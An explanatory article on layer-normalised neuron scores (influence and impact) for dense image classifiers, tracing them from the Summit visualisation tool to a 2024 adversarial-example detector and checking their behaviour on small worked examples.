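# Influence and impact: layer-normalised neuron scores and their use in visualising dense neural networks

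## What a dense network computes and what it means to score a neuron

Influence and impact are two scores for the neurons of an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each image to one of several classes. The same network produces different scores for different images. To compute the scores for an image, an analyst records the number each neuron outputs, its activation, and divides it by the total for the neuron's layer. The analyst can then draw the network as a graph and colour the neurons that score high. Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024) gave the two scores this form in *Topological safeguard for evasion attack interpreting the neural networks' behavior*. They adapted influence from *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019), which presented a visual tool for a larger kind of classifier.

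The 2024 scores were intended for security. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues used them to build a detector for adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them. In an image, the added noise can be too faint for a person to notice. But people can also read a picture of a network with some neurons lit up as an explanation, taking those neurons to be the reason the model chose "cancer". Whether that reading is right depends on what the rest of the network does with a neuron's output, which is mostly multiplication and addition.

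### The arithmetic of a dense layer

In a dense layer, also called a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. Each connection has a weight, a number that training sets. The neuron multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, sums the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the result. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, write this for a whole layer at once; for a single neuron j it comes to

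aⱼ = σ(Σₖ wⱼₖ aₖ + bⱼ)

where aₖ is the activation of neuron k in the previous layer, wⱼₖ is the weight that neuron j applies to it, bⱼ is the bias and σ is the activation function. For the first layer, the incoming activations are simply the input.

The weights matter as much as the activations. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, give an invented animal classifier in which a neuron for paws has the low activation 0.17, but a weight of 18 on its connection to "dog". It adds 3.06 to the score for dog. A neuron for two legs has an activation of 0.98, close to its maximum, and a weight of 0.05 to "dog", so it adds about 0.05. It fires almost six times as strongly as the paw neuron and counts for about a sixtieth as much. (Real networks do not come with neurons labelled by body part, as the same notes warn.)

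Two activation functions appear repeatedly in work on influence and impact. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a weighted sum of 2, ReLU gives 2 and the sigmoid gives 0.88. For a sum of 8, ReLU gives 8 and the sigmoid gives 0.9997.

The last layer of a classifier usually has one neuron per class. Each neuron's value before conversion to a probability is called its logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Logits are usually converted to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged.

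### Convolutional channels and the dense block at the end

Image classifiers seldom consist only of dense layers. They mostly detect edges, textures and shapes in convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and compute a weighted sum with the same weights at each position. Each kernel produces a two-dimensional map of numbers, called a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) represents the activations of a convolutional layer as a cube in which each cell is a neuron, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel.

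Hohman and colleagues use the word "neuron" differently, to mean a whole channel. A channel's activation is a two-dimensional map, which they reduce to its maximum because an average could dampen a strong but local response. However, the maximum doesn't distinguish a channel that reaches 9 at one spot from one that reaches 9 everywhere. A dense neuron needs no such reduction because it has only one activation. Its effect on a neuron in the next layer is also a single number, the activation times the weight, whereas a channel's contribution to a channel in the next layer is another two-dimensional map that must itself be reduced.

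Many networks have both convolutional and dense layers. They flatten the last convolutional maps into one long list of numbers and pass it to a short stack of dense layers, which classifies the input. According to the survey *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), well-known designs typically have two to four dense layers. The VGG networks, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), have three, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 neurons. The last layer has one neuron for each class. Some later designs save parameters by averaging each map instead of flattening it, which leaves a smaller dense block to study.

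The dense-network scores cover only this final block. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, attached a dense block to VGG16, a 16-layer network, to classify images of breast tissue as cancer or non-cancer. The study drew only the 770 neurons in the dense block, out of 4,694 in the model. Drawing all of them would have taken several times the effort, and the VGG16 part had already been trained on other images, so it was not specific to the cancer task. These are sensible reasons, but the graph begins with features that the convolutional layers have already extracted and does not show how they extracted them. If the classifier relies on a stain or a scanner artefact, the graph may contain a highly active neuron with no indication of what it responds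 to.

### An example small enough to check by hand

A network with three inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong with a neuron score. The hidden neurons sit between the input and the output, and they use ReLU. The input is x = (2, 1, 1), and the outputs A and B have no bias.

| Hidden neuron | Weights on the inputs | Bias | Sum before ReLU | Activation | Weight to A | Weight to B |
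|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| h4 | (−1, 0, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The logit of A is 2·3 + 1·2 = 8. The logit of B is 1·2 + 5·0 = 2. The network predicts A, and a softmax would give A a probability of 99.75%.

The neuron with the highest activation is h1, but its weights to outputs A and B are both zero, so its activation has no effect on the prediction.

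The neuron h1 is a deliberately extreme case, since weights of exactly zero would be unusual in a trained network. Milder cases seem fairly common, though. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a network can extract a characteristic of its input without that characteristic ever affecting the output. For example, a classifier given an image of a dog on a lawn may have neurons that respond to the grass. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) notes more generally that features unrelated to the target object still appear in the hidden activations.

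### Three questions about one neuron

Someone who asks whether a neuron is important could be asking how strongly it fires, how much it contributes to this particular output, or what would change without it. In the example, these questions have different answers.

A neuron's activation is how strongly it fires, and an analyst can record it in a single run of the network. The order is h1, h2, h3, h4.

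How much a neuron contributes to an output depends on the weights that come after it. In the example, each logit is just a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so a neuron's contribution is its activation times the weight connecting it to that logit. h2 contributes 6 to A's logit of 8, h3 contributes 2, and h1 contributes nothing. A contribution can also be negative. If the weight from h2 to A were −2, the same activation of 3 would lower A's logit by 6. ReLU activations are never negative, so they don't show whether a neuron raises or lowers an output.

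An analyst can find out what would change without a neuron by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero or another fixed value and rerunning the rest of the network. The table shows the results for ablation to zero.

| Neuron set to zero | Activation before | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Logits afterwards (A, B) | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
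| h1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8, 2 | 99.75% |
| h2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2, 2 | 50% |
| h3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6, 0 | 99.75% |
| h4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8, 2 | 99.75% |

Only h2 determines which class wins; without it, the two classes tie. h3 contributes 2 points to A, a quarter of the winning logit, but it contributes the same 2 points to B, so removing it doesn't change the probabilities. Because h3 matters to the logit of A but not to the choice between A and B, an analyst who reports a contribution ought to name the quantity it contributes to.

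h4 does nothing for this input, so it scores zero in every column, although its weight of 5 to B is the largest in the output layer. For x = (0, 1, 2) it would have an activation of 2, the logits would be 8 and 10, and the network would predict B. That change to the input is too big to count as an adversarial example, but an attacker trying to flip the prediction would still care about h4. Olah and colleagues account for this case by distinguishing what a network detected (its activations), what would change its behaviour (the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes) and what caused its present behaviour (attribution, a division of the output among the units that produced it).

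In the example, contribution and ablation agree on the logits. Setting h2 to zero lowers A by exactly 6 points, which equals h2's contribution, because the network is shallow. Suppose a later ReLU neuron received 4 from one neuron and −6 from another. Its sum would be −2 and its activation zero. A small change in either input would leave the activation at zero, so a gradient-based estimate would assign both inputs no effect. But ablating the second input would raise the activation to 4. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, draws the same distinction for features, which are patterns of activation that researchers extract with a separately trained model. Attribution there is a local linear approximation of the effect of switching off a feature, while ablation measures the full effect, including nonlinearities.

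Activation can be a poor stand-in for the other two. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) tested this on GoogLeNet, a convolutional image classifier. For 100 images, they took the ten top-ranked filters (channels, in the terms used here), ablated them one at a time and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. Activation had a correlation of 0.07 with that fall, while activation multiplied by the gradient had a correlation of 0.92.

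Both figures need careful interpretation. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that removing one filter at a time is nearly the same as taking a gradient, so the test favours the gradient-based score. They also appear to have ranked raw activations from nine layers together, so some of the failure may come from differences in scale between layers rather than from activation itself. Dividing by the layer total would address the differences in scale, but it would not help with a filter like h1.

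Research on language models has begun to reflect the distinction in its scores. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature one score for how it relates to the text that activates it and another for how it relates to the model's output. The dense-network scores predate that work, and both use only the activations from a single run.

### Why divide by the layer total

Raw activations from different layers are hard to compare. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues encountered this problem because their impact score compares a neuron's output with its inputs from the earlier layer. If the earlier layer uses ReLU and the later one uses a sigmoid, the inputs have no upper limit but the output cannot exceed 1. If a sigmoid is applied to the two outputs in the example, A becomes 0.9997 while the hidden activations are 5, 3 and 2, so the winning class looks like one of the least active units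 in the network. The group's earlier study did not have this problem because its dense block used ReLU throughout.

Even an all-ReLU network has a version of this problem. If we multiply every weight and bias going into the example's hidden layer by 10, and divide every weight coming out by 10, the activations become 50, 30, 20 and 0, but the logits are still 8 and 2. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, so the absolute size of a ReLU activation is partly an accident of how training distributed the weights.

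The remedy is to replace each activation with its share of the layer's total:

αⱼ = aⱼ / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

where n is the number of neurons in the layer. Neither ReLU nor the sigmoid produces negative values, so every share lies between 0 and 1, and the shares in a layer add up to 1. The hidden neurons of the example get 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, with or without the factor of 10. With sigmoid outputs, A gets 0.53 and B gets 0.47. (That near-tie is the work of the sigmoid, which had already flattened logits of 8 and 2 to 0.9997 and 0.88 before any division.)

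Normalisation divides every score in a layer by the same number, so the neurons' order stays the same. Neuron h1 still comes first, with half of its layer's total, even though it has no connection to either output.

"Layer-normalised" and "influence" have other meanings elsewhere in machine learning. Here, an analyst normalises recorded activations by division. This differs from LayerNorm, an operation inside many networks that recentres and rescales a layer's values during the computation. "Influence" here means a property of a neuron for one input, not the effect of a training example on the finished model.

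## How Summit builds a graph from normalised scores

Scoring neurons by their share of a layer's activation came to dense networks from Summit. Hohman and colleagues built Summit for InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The right class is among InceptionV1's top five predictions 89.5% of the time. Its convolutional layers are grouped into inception modules, each containing several layers that run in parallel. Summit's graph treats the last layer of each module as one layer, which gives nine layers, named from mixed3a (nearest the input) to mixed5b (nearest the output). The paper discusses dense layers in only a few sentences.

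Summit summarises a whole class of images at a time. Hohman and colleagues argue that explanations of single images become tiresome after a handful, and that each image may contain objects other than the one in its label. They therefore combine roughly 1,200 images per class into an attribution graph, which shows the channels that matter for the class and the connections between them. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes Summit as unable to explain individual samples. However, Hohman and colleagues point out that the procedure can also run on a single image. Each channel is then either on the list or not, which is the same binary form that Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues gave to influence in dense networks.

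### Which channels fire for a class

Summit first runs every image of the class through the network and records the maximum of each channel. For each layer, this produces a table with one row per image and one column per channel. Hohman and colleagues describe two ways to turn the table into a score for the class.

In Method 1, each image votes for its k most active channels, and a channel's score is the number of votes it receives.

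In Method 2, the number of votes varies from image to image. Summit first divides each channel's maximum by the sum of the maxima for that image and layer, so that the resulting shares add up to 1. These shares are normalised activations, calculated from each channel's maximum instead of a dense neuron's single activation. Summit then gives one of the image's votes to each channel, starting with the strongest, until their combined share reaches a set threshold.

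The two methods can disagree even on a tiny example, such as this invented class of three images and layer of five channels. The threshold is high because there are so few channels.

| Image | Maxima of channels c1 to c5 | Votes under Method 1 (k = 2) | Votes under Method 2 (threshold 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13, 3, 2, 1, 1 | c1, c2 | c1 |
| 2 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | c1, c2 | c1, c2, c3 |
| 3 | 2, 8, 6, 3, 1 | c2, c3 | c2, c3 |
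| Score for the class | | c1: 2, c2: 3, c3: 1 | c1: 2, c2: 2, c3: 2 |

In image 1, c1 has 65% of the total, but Method 1 still gives a vote to c2. In image 2, the activations are close together, and Method 1 cuts off c3 although it is nearly as strong as c2. Hohman and colleagues prefer Method 2 for these two reasons. They also found that the channel maxima often followed a power law, with a few very high values and many low ones. This distribution suits a cut-off that depends on the values.

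Summit uses a threshold of 3% of the layer's total activation, which usually covers far fewer than 3% of its channels. Suppose that, for one image, the three strongest channels in a layer of 500 hold 1.6%, 1.2% and 0.9% of the total. The first two add up to 2.8% and the third would take the sum past 3%, so only the first two are counted for that image.

The paper words the stopping rule in two ways. Its formula takes as many channels as fit within the threshold, as in the table above, while the sentence explaining it continues until the sum exceeds the threshold, which would add one more channel. Among hundreds of channels the difference is small. In a small dense layer it could decide everything. Every active hidden neuron in the four-neuron example of the previous section holds at least 20% of the total, so under the formula a 3% threshold would select none of them. (There is a similar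 slip in the normalisation: the text divides by the total for the image, but the printed formula sums over images. The text fits the purpose of the method.)

Under either method, a channel's score is the number of images for which it is selected, so a channel that only just qualifies for 900 images scores higher than one that has the strongest activation for 600. The count draws on all images of the class, with no stated exception for those the network misclassifies.

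The scores need only one forward pass per image, because they ignore what the rest of the network does with a channel. This omission caused a problem for Hohman and colleagues, who found five channels that responded to irrelevant features whatever the image or class. One of them, channel 67 of mixed3a, responds to the frame of the image. Because these channels were always highly active, they appeared important for many classes. Hohman and colleagues removed the five by hand and recomputed every graph. This was a sensible repair, but it depended on someone recognising the channels as irrelevant, and Summit has no automatic test for irrelevance.

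### Which channels feed which

A list of active channels does not show how they became active. Hohman and colleagues therefore measure connection influence, which is how much one channel contributes to another in the next layer.

They call the calculation trivial for dense layers. The connection influence of one neuron on another is proportional to the first neuron's activation times the weight between them. For an output neuron, this is the contribution from the earlier example, where h2 contributed 6 to A and h1, the most active neuron, contributed nothing. Connection influence therefore reflects this contribution, while normalised activation does not.

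In a convolutional layer the same idea takes more work. Each channel of the new layer is a sum of maps, one for each channel of the layer before:

Yⱼ = X₁ ∗ K₁ⱼ + X₂ ∗ K₂ⱼ + … + Xₙ ∗ Kₙⱼ

Here Xᵢ is channel i of the earlier layer, Kᵢⱼ is the slice of the kernel that applies to it, and ∗ stands for convolution, a sliding weighted sum. The term Xᵢ ∗ Kᵢⱼ is what channel i contributes to channel j before the bias and the activation function. This contribution is a two-dimensional map, which Hohman and colleagues reduce to its maximum. They considered summing the map instead, but a sum may reflect how many places in the image show a feature, such as a dog's ear, and they wanted to measure how strongly the feature appears anywhere in the image.

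Summit takes the maximum of each channel's contribution separately, although the network adds the contributions at each position. Suppose channels P and Q feed a third channel, and the maps have four positions. P contributes 4, 0, 0 and −3, and Q contributes −5, 1, 1 and 2. The sums are −1, 1, 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0, 1, 1 and 0. P has a connection influence of 4 and Q has 2, so P looks like the main source, but the third channel is active only at the two positions where P contributes nothing. This can't happen in a dense layer, because each contribution is a single number and these numbers add up to the neuron's input.

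The graph also tends to omit suppression. If a channel's contribution is strongly negative everywhere, its maximum is also negative, so it will rarely rank among the strongest inputs. An analyst would not learn from the graph that the network recognised one animal partly because a detector for another stayed inactive.

For each image and each receiving channel, Hohman and colleagues record the five channels with the largest connection influence. They use a fixed number, as in Method 1, because influence values followed a power law less often than activations did. For each pair of channels, they then count the images in the class for which that connection is in the top five. When a connection between two of the nine main layers passes through an inner layer of an inception module, they give it the smaller of the values for its two steps.

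### Joining the two with PageRank

Each class now has a graph whose nodes are channels, scored in the first step, and whose edges are connections, weighted in the second. Such a graph typically has a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand edges, which is too many to draw. Hohman and colleagues use the Personalized PageRank algorithm to choose what to keep.

Google developed PageRank to rank web pages by their links. Gleich (2014), in *PageRank Beyond the Web*, explains it with an imaginary surfer who tosses a coin at every page. On heads the surfer follows a random link, and on tails the surfer jumps to a page that need not be linked. A page ranks highly if the surfer is often there. In the standard version the surfer may jump to any page, while in the personalised version the jumps favour particular pages, so those pages and the ones near them rank higher.

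The calculation repeats one update:

new ranks = d · P · (old ranks) + (1 − d) · v

where P holds the probabilities of moving along each link, v holds the probabilities of jumping to each page, and d is the chance of following a link. The ranks settle because every repetition shrinks the remaining error by a factor of d or better. After k repetitions the error is at most 2dᵏ, as Gleich shows. Hohman and colleagues ran 100 repetitions with the software library NetworkX. They do not give their value of d, but NetworkX's *pagerank* function uses 0.85 by default, and at that value the error after 100 repetitions is below two ten-millionths. The ranks are therefore an accurate answer to the question that the graph poses, whatever that question is worth.

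In Summit the surfer walks between channels. It is more likely to jump to channels that were highly active for many images, and to follow connections that were in the top five for many images. Before running the algorithm, Hohman and colleagues normalise the activation scores a second time, separately from the division by the total in Method 2. They divide the scores in each layer by the layer's largest score, so the top channel in every layer gets 1. They do this because layers differ in how many connections they can have, and the first and last layers, which have a neighbour on only one side, would otherwise rank low.

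Whether PageRank corrects the weakness of activation scores depends on the direction in which the surfer follows edges. The dense example shows why, using the contributions to A and B as edge weights (6 from h2 to A, 2 from h3 to each output). The surfer jumps only to hidden neurons, in proportion to their normalised activations, and d is 0.85. A surfer at a neuron with no onward edge always jumps.

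| Hidden neuron | Normalised activation | PageRank, edges forward only | PageRank, edges in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| h2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| h3 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

If edges run only from input to output, the surfer can reach a neuron in the first layer only by jumping, so the ranks in that layer are just rescaled activation scores. h1 stays on top even though it connects to nothing. If the surfer can also follow edges backwards, h2 gains from its strong connection to A and h1 falls to last place.

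The paper describes the graph as directed, from earlier layers to later ones. But the stated concern that the last layer would rank too low makes more sense if the surfer can move in both directions, since with only forward edges, visits would accumulate in the last layer. Before relying on the ranks in the early layers, readers can check the graph-building code that Hohman, Park and colleagues published in *summit notebooks* (2020).

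Hohman and colleagues make the final selection by applying Method 2 again, to the PageRank values. In each layer, they keep the channels with the highest values until those values add up to 7.5% of the layer's total. The selected channels and the connections between them form the attribution graph.

The graph ends at mixed5b, one step short of the class scores. It has no edges to the output for "white wolf" or any other class, and its calculation uses no weights into the output neurons. The class affects the graph only through the choice of images. An attribution graph therefore shows which channels are active and well connected when the network processes images of white wolves. A channel that responds to snow could rank highly because many of the photographs contain snow, even if the last layer gave it no positive weight for "white wolf".

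### What the analyst sees

Summit shows the graph in the Attribution Graph View, the largest of three linked views in a web browser. Each of the nine layers is a row, with mixed3a at the bottom and mixed5b at the top. Summit represents each channel with a feature visualisation, a synthetic image made by adjusting random noise until it activates the channel as strongly as possible. These images can be hard to decipher, so pointing at one brings up the ten patches from real images that activate the channel most.

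The size of a node shows how many images of the class had that channel among their most active, and the thickness of an edge shows how many had that connection among the strongest. PageRank decides which channels appear but does not affect their size, so the largest node in a row is the one most often active and may not have the highest rank. A slider that thins out crowded graphs also works by activation count. Readers who treat size as importance are therefore relying only on the activation counts from the first step of the method, which ignore connections.

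The other two views help an analyst choose a class. The Embedding View shows all 1,000 classes as dots, with classes that activate similar channels close together. It positions the dots using UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. An analyst can switch between layers and watch the dots move, which is how Hohman and colleagues noticed that "horsecart" sits among machines in some layers and among animals in others. The Class Sidebar lists the classes by similarity to the selected one. For each class, it shows the network's accuracy and a small histogram of the probabilities the network assigned. An analyst can also sort by accuracy to find the classes the network classifies badly.

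Summit's graphs take a moderate amount of computation to prepare but little to view. On a workstation with eight GPUs, Hohman and colleagues aggregated the activations and influences, built the attribution graphs and did the post-processing for all 1,000 classes in under 24 hours. One class takes a few minutes on one GPU, including about 30 seconds for PageRank. Connection influence takes more computation than activation because the software has to compute every intermediate map, whereas the network would only need their sum. In a dense layer, influence adds almost no extra computation because each contribution is one multiplication. Even so, the dense-network influence score adapts only the activation step.

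### Hand-set thresholds and other measures of importance

Summit's three main settings are 3% for activations, five connections per receiving channel and 7.5% for PageRank. Hohman and colleagues chose the kind of cut-off for each step after looking at how the values were distributed, and they list the settings among the topics for future work. They write that in their tests the choices made little difference as the number of images grew, but they give no measurements. Even if that holds for a class of 1,200 images, it is little reason to trust the threshold for a score computed from one image. A channel that narrowly misses the cut-off for one white wolf image may narrowly make it for the next, and counting across the class smooths this out. With a single image, the neuron gets a 0 where a slightly looser threshold would have given it a 1.

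The method also needs some changes to work with other networks. Hohman and colleagues say VGG is easy to accommodate, while ResNets would need extra edges in the graph because they have connections that skip layers.

Summit describes its combination of activation counts and PageRank as one option among several, noting that researchers had not agreed on the best way to compute attribution. It suggests replacing activations with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's value backwards through the network and gives each neuron a relevance score. This would tie each channel to the class output, which the existing graph never reaches. The rest of the procedure could stay the same, because scores must be combined over positions and images whichever measure of importance is used.

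## How influence, impact and their companion scores are defined for dense networks

In a 2022 study of defences against adversarial examples, published in *Neural Computing and Applications*, Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues drew a dense classifier as a graph and coloured its neurons by a score of their own, impact. (A free online copy of the study is dated 2024.) In their 2024 paper on detecting adversarial examples, they revised impact and added three scores: influence (adapted from Summit), input proportion and specialisation.

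Each score applies to one neuron and one image. All the scores are based mainly on recorded activations, and only the 2022 version of impact also uses the network's connection weights.

### The behaviour graph

The scores belong to a behaviour graph, which has a node for every neuron in the dense classifier and an edge for every connection. Each edge points from one layer to the next and has as its value the activation of the neuron it leaves.

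Graph theorists call this a weighted digraph, a graph whose edges have directions and numbers. The word "weighted" is misleading here, because the numbers are not the connection weights that the network learned in training. In the four-neuron example with input (2, 1, 1), both edges leaving h1 carry 5 and both edges leaving h2 carry 3. The edge from h1 therefore has the largest number of any edge into A, even though h1's connection to A has no effect.

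Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues chose the name because they think the activations and the connections between neurons determine how the model behaves. That is true of the network, but the graph leaves out the learned weights and biases, so nobody could work out the logits of A and B from the graph alone.

In the drawings, the input neurons of the dense block form a round cluster in the middle, the hidden neurons surround them, and the two output neurons sit to the right. The drawings omit input neurons with zero activation. The classifier shown has only one hidden layer, but Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues note in slides for a September 2025 talk in Paris that the same construction works for any number of hidden layers.

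The formal definition also assumes that the model classifies the image correctly. Adversarial examples are designed to be misclassified, but the detector needs graphs of them as well as of ordinary images. In practice, Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues apply the same procedure to both, and the calculation does not depend on whether the prediction is correct.

### Impact in 2022: output minus weighted inputs

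The first version of impact compares what a neuron sends out with what it receives:

impactⱼ = aⱼ − Σₖ wⱼₖ aₖ

Here aⱼ is the neuron's own activation, and the sum is over the activations of the neurons in the previous layer, each multiplied by the weight on its connection to this neuron. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation without the bias.

In the example, h1 receives 2·2 = 4 and its bias raises the output to 5, so its impact is 1. The weighted inputs to h4 sum to −1, which ReLU turns into an output of 0, so its impact is also 1. The impacts of the hidden neurons are 1, 1, 0 and 1.

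Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues interpret a positive impact as a positive influence on the prediction and a negative impact as a negative influence, with higher values meaning a greater effect. By this interpretation, h1, h2 and h4 in the example help the prediction equally, although h4 is inactive and h1 has no working connection to either class.

According to the paper, impacts from different images are on different scales, so an analyst should not compare a neuron's value in one graph with its value in another. The analyst can still compare how many neurons have low or relevant values by setting the standard for "low" separately for each graph.

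The formula uses a neuron's incoming connections, but neurons in the first layer of the dense block have none within the block. The 2022 drawings still colour these input neurons, though the paper gives no separate rule for them. If the missing sum counts as zero, an input neuron's impact equals its activation.

### Impact in 2024: normalised output minus an average

The 2024 classifier used the sigmoid, and Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues revised the formula because ReLU and sigmoid activations are on different scales.

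The 2022 impact formula goes wrong if we put a sigmoid on the two outputs of the example. A receives 8 and outputs 0.9997, so its impact is about −7.0. B receives 2 and outputs 0.88, so its impact is about −1.1. A, the winning class, gets a much more negative score only because the sigmoid reduces its value by more.

The new version replaces every activation with its normalised activation α, the neuron's share of its layer's total:

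impactⱼ = αⱼ − (Σₖ αₖ) / m

where the sum again runs over the layer before, and m is the number of neurons in that layer. The subtracted term is therefore the average normalised activation of the layer before.

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues describe the 2024 version as a slight modification that adds normalisation. It also removes the connection weights and replaces the sum with an average, which they do not discuss. In the 2022 version, two neurons in the same layer could receive different amounts because each applied its own weights, whereas the 2024 version subtracts the same amount from every neuron in a layer.

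In the example, the input layer has activations of 2, 1 and 1, which give shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The shares add up to 1, so their mean across the three neurons is 0.33. The table applies both versions to the whole network, using the logits as the activations of A and B.

| Neuron | Weighted inputs | Output | Impact, 2022 | Normalised activation | Average of the layer before | Impact, 2024 |
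|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| h2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| h3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| h4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The two versions score most of the network differently. Neuron h4 drops from joint first among the hidden neurons to last, and A rises from zero to the highest score. Although both papers use the same name, a result obtained with one version is not evidence about the other.

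The normalisation removes the effect of a layer's scale, as Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues wanted. If we rescale the hidden layer by 10 as before, leaving the logits unchanged, the 2022 impacts of the hidden neurons become 10, 10, 0 and 10, while the 2024 impacts do not change.

The 2024 paper divides the new score into five ranges. A neuron with a score far above zero modifies the values it receives "highly and positively", and one with a score slightly above zero does so slightly. A score of zero means the neuron leaves the values unchanged, and the two negative ranges mirror the positive ones. The paper gives no thresholds between slight and high, so an analyst has to judge the difference from the spread of scores in the graph. By this reading, h2 barely changes the values it receives, although it is the neuron whose removal makes A and B tie.

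Taken literally, the 2024 definition covers only hidden neurons, because it refers to both a layer before and a layer after. But the layer after only identifies the edge that carries the neuron's activation. Output neurons also have activations, so the definition extends naturally to A and B in the table. Extending it to input neurons is harder because they have nothing to subtract.

The printed formula may also differ from what the software calculated. In their summary of the detector's dataset, Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues list a minimum impact of −0.998. But a normalised activation is never negative, and the shares in the layer before add up to 1, so the formula cannot give less than −1/m. A score near −1 would require a preceding layer with a single neuron, and every layer before the output layer in this classifier was far wider than that. Perhaps the software treated the first or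 last layer differently. Anyone reimplementing the score should check this before comparing values with the published ones.

### Influence: the neurons that hold a set share of the activation

The binary influence score marks the most active neurons in each layer, and a threshold p between 0 and 1 controls how many. An analyst sorts a layer's normalised activations from highest to lowest and adds them up in that order until the total reaches p. The neurons included in the total get an influence of 1, and the others get 0.

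For the hidden layer of the example at p = 0.5, the calculation is short.

| Neuron, in order | Normalised activation | Running total | Influence at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| h2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| h3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| h4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Only hidden neuron h1 has any influence, and it cannot affect the output. In the input layer, the first input has half of the total score.

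In symbols, let α₍₁₎ be the largest normalised activation in the layer, α₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. The formal definition finds the number r for which

α₍₁₎ + … + α₍ᵣ₎ ≤ p < α₍₁₎ + … + α₍ᵣ₊₁₎

and gives an influence of 1 to the first r neurons. This doesn't quite match the procedure in words. According to the explanation in the paper, one adds activations until the total is equal to or higher than p, which includes the neuron that crosses the threshold. The formula leaves that neuron out. In the table above the total lands on 0.5 exactly, so both rules flag h1 and nothing else. At p = 0.6 the formula would still flag only h1, while the rule in words would also flag h2.

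Summit has the same mismatch, but it matters more in a small layer. With two non-negative outputs, the winning class always holds more than half of the layer's total unless there is a tie. At p = 0.5 the formula therefore flags neither output neuron, whereas the rule as worded flags the winner. This happens in the example's output layer, where A holds 0.8. It can also happen in a hidden layer. For the input (0, 1, 2), h2 has 4/7 (57%) of the hidden activation, and the formula flags no hidden neuron. In their slides, Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues describe the flagged neurons as those whose cumulative activation reaches p, which agrees with the wording and not the formula.

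Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues used p = 0.5 in their experiment. The average influence in the resulting dataset was 0.074, so the score flagged about 7% of the neurons. They don't explain why they chose 0.5, and they acknowledge that their settings may not be the best.

They call the score influence because one can understand a neuron's activation as how influential the neuron is in the classification. This is an assumption, and the definition does not test it. They describe the score more exactly when they write that it highlights the neurons in each layer with the highest activation values.

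### Which part of Summit became influence

The dense-network influence score comes from Method 2 in Summit, Hohman and colleagues' rule for counting active channels. The name is misleading because they use "influence" for the connections between channels.

The same rule applies to a dense neuron's single activation, but the threshold rose from 3% to 50%, and the influence score covers one image instead of adding up the results for a class.

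Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues' influence is a score for neurons and is not adapted from Summit's connection influence, which scores edges. A reader who knows Summit and sees h1 highlighted as "influential" could easily assume that h1 feeds the next layer strongly, but the score contains no information about that.

The 2024 paper also describes no counterpart to Summit's removal of always-active channels or to its PageRank step.

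### Input proportion: how many inputs are not zero

Input proportion is the fraction of a neuron's incoming activations that are not zero:

input proportion = number of non-zero incoming activations / number of incoming connections

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues introduced this score in the 2024 paper and explain it with cats and dogs. Suppose a neuron responds to snouts, which in their example dogs have and cats don't, so it is zero for every cat image. An attacker then alters a cat image very slightly so that the model classifies it as a dog. Because the change is small, most of the neurons that were zero for the original image are still zero. The detector receives an image labelled "dog" with the number of zeros typical of a cat, which is unusual for a dog.

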